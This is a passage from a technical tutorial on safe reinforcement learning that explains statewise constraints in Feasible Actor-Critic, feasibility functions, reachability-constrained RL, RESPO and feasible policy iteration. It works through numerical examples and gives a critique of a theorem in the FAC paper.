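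Switching earlier requires a reliable warning and a backup policy that can handle the state in which it takes over. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) tested such a switch on a simulated cart balancing a pole. One backup policy led to no mistakes over three seeds, but the worst led to more than 25. On this task, every mistake happened after the backup had taken control, because the switch came too late. Before a typical failure, the backup's ensemble of critics disagreed sharply, which suggests that the backup had little training in those states. The paper proposes continuing to train the backup policy during exploration.

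## A separate constraint for every state

SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC each use a single multiplier, so they enforce their limits only on average over states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) instead sets a separate limit for each state. Its algorithm, FAC, extends SAC and also tries to identify the states from which no policy can meet the limit.

### What an average over starting states hides

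Suppose a robot starts each episode at A or B with equal probability. Its expected discounted cost return is 2 from A and 18 from B, and the discounted budget is 10. The average is 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint, even though the robot's expected cost from B is nearly twice the budget.

Maximising reward can lead an agent to choose such a policy. Suppose each unit of cost yields 1 unit of reward from A and 2 from B, where the dangerous short cut saves more time, and that the cost from either start cannot exceed 18. With an average budget of 10, the agent does best by incurring a cost of 18 from B and 2 from A, for an average return of (2 + 36)/2 = 19. A limit of 10 at each start reduces the average return to (10 + 20)/2 = 15.

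Ma and colleagues object that an average constraint allows individual states to be unsafe and doesn't identify them. Their further objection, that tail constraints such as WCSAC's do not solve the problem because they still average over starting states, is only partly true. In the example, half of the episodes start at B, so the CVaR of whole episodes at α = 0.5 is at least 18, and a tail constraint at that level would rule the policy out. But if only one episode in a hundred started at B, and the cost from each start were always exactly 2 or 18, the worst tenth of episodes would average 3.6, well within the budget. With costs this predictable, WCSAC's constraint would not catch the problem in either case, because its tail measure leaves out differences between starting states. A statewise limit on the expected cost, however, still allows rare episodes with very high costs.

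### States that no policy can save

A requirement that the policy be safe from every state is often impossible to satisfy. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², and its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 10 m/s it needs 100/10 = 10 metres, and at 20 m/s it needs 40. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is only 8 metres away, it will crash whatever the policy does, although full braking would reduce the speed at impact to 4.5 m/s.

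Starting from a given state, a policy can therefore remain safe if and only if the distance is at least the stopping distance. (One caption in the paper reverses this inequality, but the appendix gives it correctly.) No policy could satisfy a constraint that also covered the other states.

Ma and colleagues trained a policy on this task with an average constraint. The reward favoured gentle braking, the constraints covered the distance to the obstacle over the next ten steps, and every training episode began in a state from which the car could stop in time. They then tested the policy from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The states from which the car avoided a collision poorly matched those from which it could have done so. Averaging was thus a problem even though the car could have stopped in time from every starting state in training. The test used only the average constraint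 and a basic policy-gradient algorithm, so it does not show that FAC would have correctly identified the states from which a collision was avoidable.

### Feasible states and the statewise constraint

Write E_π[C | s] for the expected discounted cost return from state s under policy π. This is the average of the safety critic's target quantity, Q_c(s, a), over the policy's actions. Ma and colleagues define the following terms:

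- A state is feasible under a policy π if E_π[C | s] ≤ d. The set of all such states is the feasible region of that policy.
- A state is infeasible if E_π[C | s] > d for every policy.
- The feasible region is the set of all states that are not infeasible. It depends on the environment, the cost function and the budget, but not on the current policy.

A policy's feasible region always lies within the overall feasible region. For example, a poor driver might crash from 15 metres away at 10 m/s, which would make that state infeasible under the driver's policy even though a better driver could avoid the crash.

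The statewise constraint requires

E_π[C | s] ≤ d  for every s in I_F,

where I_F is the set of possible starting states that are feasible. FAC looks for the policy with the highest expected return that satisfies this condition. In principle, one policy can satisfy it for all these states at once, even though the definition of feasibility allows a different policy for each state. This is because the policy that minimises expected discounted cost does so from every state simultaneously.

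The feasibility condition limits an expected sum of costs, so violations can still occur from a feasible state. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. With a budget of 10, every state in the braking task is feasible, including those in which a crash is certain. The budget must be zero and costs must never be negative for "feasible" to have its intuitive meaning, that the agent can still avoid violations from that state, because the expected cost is then zero only if violations have probability zero. In their navigation experiments, Ma and colleagues used a discounted budget of 10, which corresponds to being unsafe in 10 percent of steps.

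Other researchers use "feasible" more strictly. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a state feasible only if some policy can satisfy the safety condition at every future step. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field's terminology as varying and often inconsistent. The "feasible regions" reported in two papers may therefore be very different sets.

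### From one multiplier to a multiplier network

A separate constraint for each state calls for a separate Lagrange multiplier, λ(s). Write E_π[R | s] for the expected discounted return from s, and p₀ for the distribution of starting states. The Lagrangian, which the policy minimises and the multipliers maximise, is

L(π, λ) = −E_{s∼p₀}[E_π[R | s]] + Σ_{s in I_F} λ(s)(E_π[C | s] − d).

This expression is unusable in practice. Nobody knows in advance which starting states are feasible, and with continuous states the sum has infinitely many terms. Ma and colleagues solve the second problem by multiplying each constraint by the probability of starting in that state. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number does not change which policies satisfy it, but it turns the sum into an average that an algorithm can estimate from sampled states:

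L(π, λ) = E_{s∼p₀}[−E_π[R | s] + λ(s)(E_π[C | s] − d)].

The average now also includes infeasible starting states. Their multipliers grow without limit, which FAC uses to detect them.

After this rescaling, λ(s) is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost in state s, however rare the state is. In the example with two starts, the right penalties are 1 at A and 2 at B, because the agent gains that much reward per unit of cost there. No single penalty would work for both starts, since at 1 the agent would still incur the full cost of 18 from B, and at 2 it would incur no cost from A.

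An algorithm cannot store a separate number for each of infinitely many states, so FAC trains a multiplier network that takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). The reward critics, the cost critic and the entropy temperature train as in SAC-Lagrangian. The actor minimises

J(π) = E[β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d)],

and the multiplier network minimises

J(λ) = E[λ(s)(d − Q_c(s, a))].

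These are the losses of SAC-Lagrangian with λ(s) in place of κ. (The extra −d in the actor's loss does not affect its gradient.) The budget minus the predicted cost is 8 at start A and −8 at start B. These differences cancel in the update of κ, so κ stays the same and creates no pressure to change the policy. With a separate multiplier for each start and a step size of 0.01, λ would rise by 0.08 at B and fall by 0.08 at A, unless it was already zero there.

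In a network, however, the multipliers are not fully separate. All states share the same weights, so an update for one state also changes λ in similar states. This helps when neighbouring states are about equally dangerous, but it is a drawback at the edge of the feasible region. In the braking task at 10 m/s, the ideal multiplier is finite at 10.1 metres and infinite at 9.9 metres, and a smooth network will blur that jump.

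FAC updates the multiplier network less often than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond. On the navigation tasks, it updates the policy every fourth gradient step and the multiplier network every twelfth. It also waits to train the multiplier network until the predicted cost is close to the budget. Ma and colleagues report that these measures make training much more stable, though they still list oscillation as a weakness. A multiplier must not be negative, and a later implementation in *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ensures this with the same log(1 + exp(x)) function that WCSAC applies to κ.

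The derivation concerns starting states, but the training losses use states from the replay buffer. In practice, FAC therefore applies the limit all along the robot's path, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose a robot always reaches, after 100 steps, a state with an expected remaining cost of 20. Discounted back to the start, that cost is 7.3, so the starting state can meet a budget of 10 although the later state exceeds it. Because it trains on the buffer, the multiplier network also learns about infeasible states that the robot enters by mistake, even if every episode starts safely.

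### How the multiplier flags infeasible states

A general property of constrained optimisation, called complementary slackness, links the best value of each multiplier to its constraint. If the constraint has room to spare, its multiplier is zero, and if the multiplier is positive, the constraint holds with equality. Adding the infeasible states gives three cases:

| Multiplier λ(s) | Expected discounted cost from s | What it indicates |
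|---|---|---|
| Zero | Below d | The state is feasible and the limit does not affect the policy |
| Positive and finite | Equal to d | The state is feasible, but the limit prevents a higher return |
| Growing without limit | Above d under every policy | The state is infeasible |

The first case would apply at A if the robot could earn no more reward once its cost reached 5. It would then stay under the budget without being penalized for cost, so the penalty weight could fall to zero.

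For the third case, suppose that even the safest policy has an expected cost of 12 from another starting state. The expected cost then exceeds the budget by at least 2 under any policy. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.02 at every update, without limit. As λ grows, the cost term in the actor's loss eventually outweighs the reward, and the policy in that state approaches the safest one available.

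This is useful only if the cost function distinguishes between bad outcomes. If every collision has a cost of 1, braking barely helps a car that is 8 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, because it lowers the cost only slightly, by delaying the crash. A cost that increased with impact speed would make the car brake. Very large multipliers can also cause problems in other states, because one policy network serves all states and a few hopeless ones can dominate its average loss. Yu and colleagues cap λ(s) at a large maximum in their algorithm to keep the Lagrangian from diverging.

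Because training ends after a finite time, a multiplier in practice counts as infinite once it exceeds some threshold. At the best policy for a state on the cost limit, a small change that raises the return must also raise the cost, and λ(s) is the ratio of the two increases. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate a threshold by dividing the average size of the reward gradient by that of the cost gradient, which gave 2 in the navigation tasks. This ratio indicates the size of a typical finite multiplier rather than the largest possible one, so the multiplier could exceed the threshold in a feasible state where incurring cost brings an unusually large reward, or remain below it in an infeasible state that the robot rarely visits. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for automated driving, uses the same three cases and also relies on a threshold chosen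 by its designers.

The multiplier provides information that the safety critic does not. The critic predicts the cost from each state, but a prediction above the budget shows only that the current policy is unsafe there, not whether a better policy would be safe. The multiplier adds up the violations over many updates, so it keeps rising only where training has repeatedly failed to bring the cost down. Ma and colleagues also point out that recognising a state exactly on the limit would require a more accurate critic than reinforcement learning usually provides.

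Ma and colleagues' evidence that the multiplier works as an indicator is one selected episode from each of two navigation tasks. In the first, λ was above 2 when moving obstacles blocked the robot's way. The robot turned and waited. λ dropped to a moderate value as the obstacles moved off and the robot drove around other objects, then reached zero as the robot approached its target. This sequence is plausible, but it does not establish that the first state was infeasible, which would mean that every possible policy led to more than 10 unsafe steps on average. Ma and colleagues did not calculate the feasible region independently for comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, later found that a multiplier network of this kind struggled to tell hazards from safe areas.

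### Why a stricter constraint cannot raise the best return

Ma and colleagues make two theoretical claims about how the statewise constraint compares with the average one. The first, about safety, is that if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the statewise constraint also meets the average constraint. This is because if the expected cost is at most 10 from every start, the average over starts is also at most 10. The converse is false, as the policy with costs of 2 and 18 shows.

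The policies that satisfy the statewise constraint are therefore a subset of those that satisfy the average constraint, so their best return cannot be higher. In the example it is lower, 15 instead of 19. Yet the paper's second claim, Theorem 9, is that the optimal return under the statewise constraint is at least as high as under the average one. The abstract presents this as a theoretical guarantee.

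Theorem 9 assumes that the return is concave, and the expected cost convex, in the state and the policy. Its claim about returns also assumes that from every start some policy stays strictly below the budget. That makes every start feasible, so the subset argument applies and the theorem can be true only when the two returns are equal.

The multipliers lead to the same conclusion. A multiplier network can output the same number for every state, which makes the statewise Lagrangian identical to the one with a single multiplier. Maximising over all functions λ(s) therefore gives a value at least as high as maximising over constants only. In Theorem 9, this inequality is reversed. Under the theorem's assumptions, the optimal Lagrangian equals minus the optimal return, so the optimal return with statewise multipliers is at most the optimal return with a single multiplier.

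The error in the proof comes from its Lemma 10. Let G(λ, s) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can achieve for state s and multiplier λ. The proof requires G to be concave in s, because a concave function's value at the average state is at least as high as the average of its values. This concavity is supposed to follow from Lemma 10, according to which minimising a jointly convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other.

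Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables gives a convex function, which need not be concave. For example, x² + y² is jointly convex, and minimising it over y gives x². If x² were concave, it would be at least 1 at x = 0, because it equals 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, but it is 0 there. Convexity reverses the inequality that the proof needs. It shows only that both optimal Lagrangians are at least as high as the value at the average state, which does not determine which of the two is higher.

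The convexity assumption is also unrealistic for navigation. A robot can be safe on either side of a hazard while the midpoint between those two positions lies inside it. The cost is then higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

The third version of the paper still contains the theorem and the lemma. In later work, Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper, prove a different kind of guarantee. They show that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy when the problem has finitely many states and actions and further technical assumptions hold.

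A statewise constraint can allow a higher return than an average constraint when some starting states are infeasible. Suppose no policy can reduce the expected cost from B below 18. An average budget of 10 then leaves at most 2 for A. The statewise constraint excludes B as infeasible and allows a cost of 10 from A. The higher return comes from excluding B, not from using more multipliers.

### Walking with a speed limit

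Ma and colleagues first tested FAC on three simulated walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5. They compared it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which also uses a single multiplier but restricts how far each update can move the policy. Each cell gives the mean return and mean speed at the end of training, over five seeds.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
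|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 1,318 / 1.46 | 1,651 / 1.30 | 2,121 / 1.48 |
| CPO | 1,303 / 1.41 | 979 / 1.32 | 1,898 / 1.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 967 / 1.43 | 1,483 / 1.67 | 2,017 / 1.52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,180 / 1.63 | 460 / 1.50 | 1,646 / 1.43 |

FAC had the highest mean return on all three robots and kept the mean speed below the limit. Some margins were small. On HalfCheetah, FAC beat CPO by 15 points, but CPO's returns had a standard deviation of 120 across seeds. FAC's largest lead over a baseline that also stayed within the limit was on Walker2d, where PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn a useful gait.

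These results are weak evidence about statewise safety, because the table reports an average speed, and a robot can average below 1.5 while exceeding 1.5 at many steps. A stricter constraint also cannot raise the best achievable return when all starts are feasible, so the statewise constraint does not in itself account for the higher returns. It could still help an imperfect algorithm learn, but the more obvious explanation is that FAC is built on SAC and the other three methods are not.

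### Point-Button and Car-Goal

The second set of experiments used two Safety Gym tasks, Point-Button and Car-Goal. The constraint allowed up to 10 percent of steps to be unsafe, or 100 steps in an episode of 1,000, which is four times the usual budget of 25. Ma and colleagues converted this to a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, in the same way as for WCSAC.

They called an episode dangerous if more than 10 percent of its steps were unsafe, and counted such episodes in 100 tests of the final policies. Returns and unsafe steps are averages over five seeds at the end of training.

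| Algorithm | Point-Button: return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes | Car-Goal: return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

FAC reduced the number of dangerous episodes from at least 52 to 3 on Point-Button and from at least 47 to 8 on Car-Goal. On Point-Button, its return was 9 percent lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's and 17 percent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. On Car-Goal, its return was 32 percent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's and 60 percent lower than that of CPO, which far exceeded the limit.

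PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal is the most informative baseline because it is the only one that met the average constraint. It was unsafe in 9.8 percent of steps on average, but 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. This is roughly what to expect when a policy's average is close to the limit and its episodes are spread evenly around that average, since about half of them will then exceed the limit. Ma and colleagues observed a similar pattern in the predicted costs of individual states in Point-Button. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the predictions were centred near 10, so about half of the states were over budget, while under FAC most were within budget.

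FAC's average was well below the limit, and that alone would reduce the number of dangerous episodes. A statewise limit has this effect because when no state may exceed 10 percent and some are below it, the average must be below 10 percent. But a user of PPO-Lagrangian could also lower the average by setting the limit at 6 percent instead of 10. The experiments did not include this comparison, so they do not show whether separate multipliers prevent dangerous episodes more effectively, or with less loss of return, than a single multiplier with a tighter limit.

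The count of dangerous episodes is also an indirect test of FAC's statewise constraint, which limits the expected cost from each state. A policy could satisfy this constraint in every state and still exceed the budget in many individual episodes. A direct test would run many episodes from each of several fixed starting states and compare the average cost from each one with the budget. In Safety Gym, the starting state includes the layout, so the test would have to repeat the same layouts.

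The baselines make it even harder to tell what caused the improvement. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are all on-policy, whereas FAC reuses old data, rewards entropy and trains twin reward critics, so the results compare two families of algorithms as well as two kinds of constraint. SAC-Lagrangian, which differs from FAC mainly in having one multiplier instead of a network, was not among the baselines. The constraint does seem to account for part of the gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later gave both kinds of multiplier the same off-policy base in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, and found a lower cost rate for FAC on five of six tasks.

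## Judging which states can still be kept safe

FAC identifies infeasible states only indirectly, through multipliers that grow past a threshold over many updates. Other methods train a separate function to estimate whether the agent can still stay safe from a given state. They usually use "feasible" in the stricter sense that the agent can avoid all future violations, which corresponds to a cost budget of zero.

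### Feasibility functions

These methods describe safety at a single step with a constraint function h(s), which is positive when the state violates the constraint. For a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, h is 1 minus the distance in metres. The cost c(s) is 1 if h(s) is positive and 0 otherwise.

A feasibility function F condenses the whole future into one number. It is at or below zero exactly when the policy avoids all violations from that state on. Nobody can check infinitely many future steps, so the common feasibility functions also satisfy a self-consistency condition, which links the value at a state to the value at the next state s′. An algorithm can then learn them from single transitions, much as SAC learns its critics. The 2026 tutorial by Yang and colleagues covers three:

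| Feasibility function | Definition | Self-consistency condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost value function | Σ γ^t c(s_t) | F(s) = c(s) + γF(s′) |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability function | the largest h(s_t) at any future step | F(s) = max{h(s), F(s′)} |
| Constraint decay function | γ^N | F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))γF(s′) |

The cost value function is the discounted cost return that SAC-Lagrangian's safety critic predicts, now with a budget of zero. The reachability function comes from a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid or reach a given set. In the constraint decay function, N is the number of steps until the first violation, and γ^N is zero if there is none. The tutorial assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state.

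Suppose the robot starts 3 metres from the wall, moves to 2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and then stays at 2 metres. With γ = 0.99, working backwards from the last row gives:

| Step | Distance | h | c | Cost value | Worst violation | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
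| 4 onwards | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At step 2, for example, the cost value is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and the worst violation is the larger of 0.5 and 0.2. All three functions are positive up to step 3 and at or below zero from step 4, so they give the same set of feasible states under this policy. Only the reachability function also measures the margin, and its value of −1 means the robot never comes closer than 2 metres.

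The other two functions are never negative, so a feasible state has a value of exactly zero. A neural network will rarely output exactly zero, so any practical test needs a tolerance, which makes it miss distant violations. At γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the test misses a single certain violation if it is more than 229 steps ahead, because 0.99^230 is 0.099. For a robot that makes ten decisions per second, that is 23 seconds. The cost value function is stricter about repeated violations. If every step after the first violation is also unsafe, the test misses them only when the first is at least 688 steps ahead.

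The reachability function has a similar weakness even without a tolerance. Its self-consistency condition does not shrink errors from one update to the next, so algorithms learn a discounted version instead:

F(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), F(s′)}.

Suppose the robot drives along 2 metres from the wall and is certain to come within 0.5 metres of it n steps later. The discounted value is then 1.5 × 0.99^n − 1, which first becomes negative at n = 41. At γ = 0.999, the violation has to be 406 steps away before the value becomes negative. The discounted function approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, but learning becomes slower.

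### Staying inside the feasible region

Preserving feasibility means choosing, from a feasible state, only actions that lead to another feasible state. The tutorial illustrates this with a car that can brake at up to 10 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s it needs 5 metres to stop, so the state is feasible if an obstacle is 5.5 metres away. A tenth of a second without braking would leave the car 4.5 metres away at the same speed, and a crash would then be unavoidable. To preserve feasibility, the car has to brake at between 4.9 and 10 m/s², and the agent can pick the action in that range with the highest return. It has to take the safest action only at the edge of the feasible region.

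Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the rule for judging states is wrong. Their controller knew the car's dynamics and replanned at every step. One rule required the car to keep a distance of k times its squared speed. With k = 0.05 this is exactly the stopping distance, but with k = 0.5 the rule requires 50 metres at 10 m/s. Under the stricter rule, the car braked immediately in situations where it could have kept its speed for a while. Another rule only checked for a collision over the next few steps. With two steps, it accepted some states from which a collision was unavoidable, so the car drove on until it could no longer stop in time. With ten steps, the car stayed safe from almost every state where that was possible.

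This illustrates one of the tutorial's theorems. If the rule used in planning or training is weaker than the real safety requirement, weakening it further makes more states look feasible, but it can only shrink the set of states from which every permitted choice stays safe. Overestimating the region therefore causes violations, while underestimating it lowers return because the agent avoids states it could have used.

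In reinforcement learning, the agent usually cannot calculate in advance the region of states that can still be kept safe. A feasibility function describes this region for only one policy, and the largest region belongs to the safest policies, which the agent has yet to find. Finding a good policy also requires knowing where safety is still possible, so the agent has to learn the region and the policy together. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main difficulty is obtaining the largest region.

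The region also depends on what the agent knows about its environment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) bases the constraint decay function on the fewest steps to a violation under any transition that an uncertain model allows. If the car's brakes might deliver anything between 5 and 10 m/s², the car is in the region at 10 m/s only if it has at least 10 metres to stop, the distance it needs with the weakest braking. Data that ruled out the weakest braking would enlarge the region.

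### Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning

Yu and colleagues constrain the worst future violation. Their policy maximises return from each feasible starting state while keeping this value at or below zero. If the starting state is infeasible, the policy minimises the worst violation regardless of reward.

The algorithm cannot apply the two objectives separately, because it does not know the region. Instead, it trains a multiplier network, as FAC does. The main change is the safety critic, Q_h(s, a), which predicts the worst violation after an action. Each round of training works as follows:

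1. The agent acts and stores h(s) along with the usual transition.
2. The reward critic trains as usual, and the safety critic trains towards the target (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q_h(s′, a′)}.
3. The policy minimises E[−Q_r(s, a) + λ(s)Q_h(s, a)], plus the entropy term in the SAC version.
4. The multiplier network raises λ(s) where Q_h is positive and lowers it where Q_h is negative, up to a large cap.

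As in FAC, the safety term comes to dominate in infeasible states. Yu and colleagues prove that this combined objective becomes equivalent to the original problem as the cap goes to infinity. The proof treats the policy's choices in feasible and infeasible states as independent, but they depend on each other when a single network represents the policy.

Yu and colleagues' convergence proof requires the critics to learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. It also assumes that one policy can satisfy the constraint from all feasible starting states. If the starting states include every feasible state, any policy that meets the constraint has the largest possible feasible region, because the constraint covers every state in it. The proof does not apply to the neural networks and continuous states that they use in practice.

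The first test of the learned region used a problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and its position and velocity must stay between −5 and 5. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of at least v², so at position 4 the point can move outwards at a speed of at most 1. The learned region closely matched the numerical solution.

The SAC version, Reachable Actor Critic (RAC), controlled a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle of radius 1, centred at a height of 1, while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lies outside that band, so the quadrotor could not track it perfectly and stay safe. Over five training runs, RAC learned to follow the circle closely within the band without violations. SAC-Lagrangian and a version of SAC with a fixed penalty had higher returns but broke the limits. A version with a hand-designed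 safety rule also had no violations, but it mostly flew horizontally.

The tests started from four positions where the quadrotor could stay safe by hovering, so they do not show how it recovers from an infeasible state. RAC's critic received the height relative to the limits, while SAC-Lagrangian's received only a 0 or 1 for each step, so part of RAC's advantage may come from this richer signal rather than the reachability constraint.

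For Safety Gym, Yu and colleagues switched to an on-policy version built on PPO, which had the lowest violation rate of the algorithms tested and a comparable or better return. The quadrotor is therefore their only test of reachability with SAC on a control task of this difficulty. Both versions had more violations early in training because they explore the boundary of the feasible region instead of staying well inside it. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts the reachability formulation for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise.

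Randomness is a more basic problem. Suppose h is −2 now, and the next state is equally likely to have a worst violation of 1 or −3. The training target averages 1 and −2, which gives about −0.5. The critic would classify the state as safe even though half of the trajectories violate the constraint. SAC's own random actions can cause the same error even in a deterministic environment.

### RESPO: the probability of a violation

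Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem with an algorithm called RESPO. It replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a probability. Let φ(s) be the probability that the policy violates the constraint at some point from state s on. It satisfies

φ(s) = max{c(s), E[φ(s′)]}.

This condition remains correct in a random environment because c is either 0 or 1. In the example above, φ is 0.5.

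Ganai and colleagues also object to minimising the worst violation when the agent is outside the feasible region. Suppose a robot is inside a hazard, with a violation of 1 at every step, and can leave only by crossing a deeper part with a violation of 1.1 for one step. A robot that minimises the worst violation stays in the hazard forever. RESPO instead minimises the discounted sum of violations, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 for staying and 1.1 for leaving. The sum also gives a better training signal because it improves whenever the agent removes any violation, not only when it reduces the largest one.

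Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the best policy under their objective returns to the feasible region whenever possible, provided γ is close enough to 1. For example, if leaving the infeasible region involved a single violation of 50, staying would have the lower discounted total violation at γ = 0.9, where its total is 10, but leaving would have the lower total at γ = 0.99.

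RESPO trains a network p(s) to estimate φ, with the target max{c(s), γp(s′)}. The discount ensures convergence but makes distant violations look less likely. A certain violation 100 steps ahead gives p = 0.37. On a deterministic path, p is the constraint decay function. The policy then minimises

E[(1 − p(s))(−V_r(s) + κV_c(s)) + p(s)V_c(s)],

where V_r and V_c are the expected discounted reward and cost returns from s, and κ is the Lagrange multiplier. Where p is 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian objective, and where p is 1, only cost counts. Dividing by 1 − p shows what happens in between: the price of cost relative to reward is κ + p/(1 − p). With κ = 3, the price is 4 at p = 0.5, 12 at p = 0.9 and 102 at p = 0.99. RESPO thus obtains a different price for each state from a probability, where FAC and RAC train a multiplier network for it. One drawback is that the added term doesn't adapt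 to the scale of rewards and costs. If violations have small numerical values, p has to be very close to 1 before the term makes a difference.

In theory, p should be the probability under the safest policy, but it is learned from the trajectories of the current one. Ganai and colleagues address this by making the critics learn fastest, then the policy, then p, then the multiplier. They prove that, with these learning speeds, a finite problem and a policy that is safe from every feasible starting state, the method converges to a locally optimal policy. Their experiments support this ordering. When p learned faster, it reflected the current policy's mistakes, and when it learned more slowly, the multiplier could become very large in the meantime. In both cases the agent became too cautious and earned little reward.

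In six simulated tasks, including navigation, a drone and a running robot, RESPO generally had the highest reward among the safety-constrained algorithms, with low violations and none on HalfCheetah. On PointButton, the reachability method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. When the worst violation replaced the discounted sum as RESPO's safety measure, with the network p kept, costs became very high. The discounted sum therefore seems essential to RESPO's results.

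RESPO also guided two drones through a narrow tunnel. It kept them away from the walls at every step and usually kept them at least 0.5 metres apart. It temporarily let them break a softer requirement to stay within 0.8 metres of each other, because only one drone could pass at a time.

RESPO updates its policy using new trajectories sampled from the current policy, not with SAC, so these results do not show whether p would remain accurate when trained on a replay buffer containing many mistakes from older policies.

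### Feasible Policy Iteration

The reachability method and RESPO both adjust a multiplier during training, and neither guarantees that an intermediate policy is safer than the one before. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, revised in 2025, remove the multiplier. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the expected return of the current policy from every state.
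2. It calculates the policy's feasibility function and thus its feasible region.
3. It updates the policy by a different rule on each side of the boundary. Inside the region, it chooses the action with the highest return among those that lead to another state in the region. Outside, it chooses the action that leads to the lowest value of the feasibility function.

Suppose the current policy in the braking task always brakes at half force, 5 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 10 metres to stop, so a car 7 metres from the obstacle at that speed is outside the policy's region. With the constraint decay function, the policy update outside the region chooses the action that delays the crash the most, which is full braking. After 0.4 seconds, the car is 3.8 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 6 m/s. Half braking would now stop it in 3.6 metres, so it has entered the old policy's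 region, and the new policy must keep it there. The starting state therefore belongs to the new policy's region.

The feasible region never shrinks from one round to the next. Taking one step with the new policy and then following the old one is at least as safe as following the old one throughout, because the new policy chooses that step to minimise the feasibility function. The same argument applies to each later step, so states where the function is zero stay at zero. Yang and colleagues also prove that the return never decreases for states in the old region, and that both functions converge geometrically to their optima, meaning the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

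These guarantees are stronger than those for the two multiplier methods, which reach only a local optimum. But they assume finitely many states and actions, a deterministic environment and exact calculations in every round. If a network wrongly places an infeasible state inside the region, the rule allows the agent to enter that state, and the proof no longer holds.

Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm had no violations on low-dimensional tasks, and fewer violations and better returns than existing methods on high-dimensional tasks. The scheme does not depend on SAC. In the braking task, the 2026 tutorial combines it with approximate dynamic programming, using one network for the policy and one for the return. After 10 rounds, the policy stayed safe only when it started in a small set of states. After 10,000 rounds, that set was close to the largest possible. This test was easy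 in one respect, because a formula supplied the feasibility function. In a second task, steering a unicycle around an obstacle, no formula was available, so a network had to learn the function along with the policy.

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that the feasibility function becomes harder to learn as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. They prove that their bound on the function's error grows as the share of violations in the data falls. A worse estimate can then make the policy unsafe again. They therefore add a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. This would be acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean deliberately causing accidents.

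### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A budget of zero suits collisions, but many tasks allow a limited cost. WCSAC handles these tasks imperfectly because its safety measure does not include the cost the agent has already incurred. Sauté RL (Sootla and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the remaining budget to the state. As Yang and colleagues explain, this turns a limit on total cost into a condition on each state, and the next state still depends only on the current state and action.

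For example, the agent might start each episode with a budget of 25 and lose 1 at every unsafe step. The remaining budget must never fall below zero. The agent can then drive through a hazard early on and avoid the same hazard later, when its budget has run out. A policy whose input covers only the robot's surroundings cannot distinguish these two situations. Yu and colleagues note that reachability covers this case too. If h is minus the remaining budget, the worst future value of h is the most the agent will exceed its budget by, and a state is feasible if the agent can finish the episode within the budget it has left.

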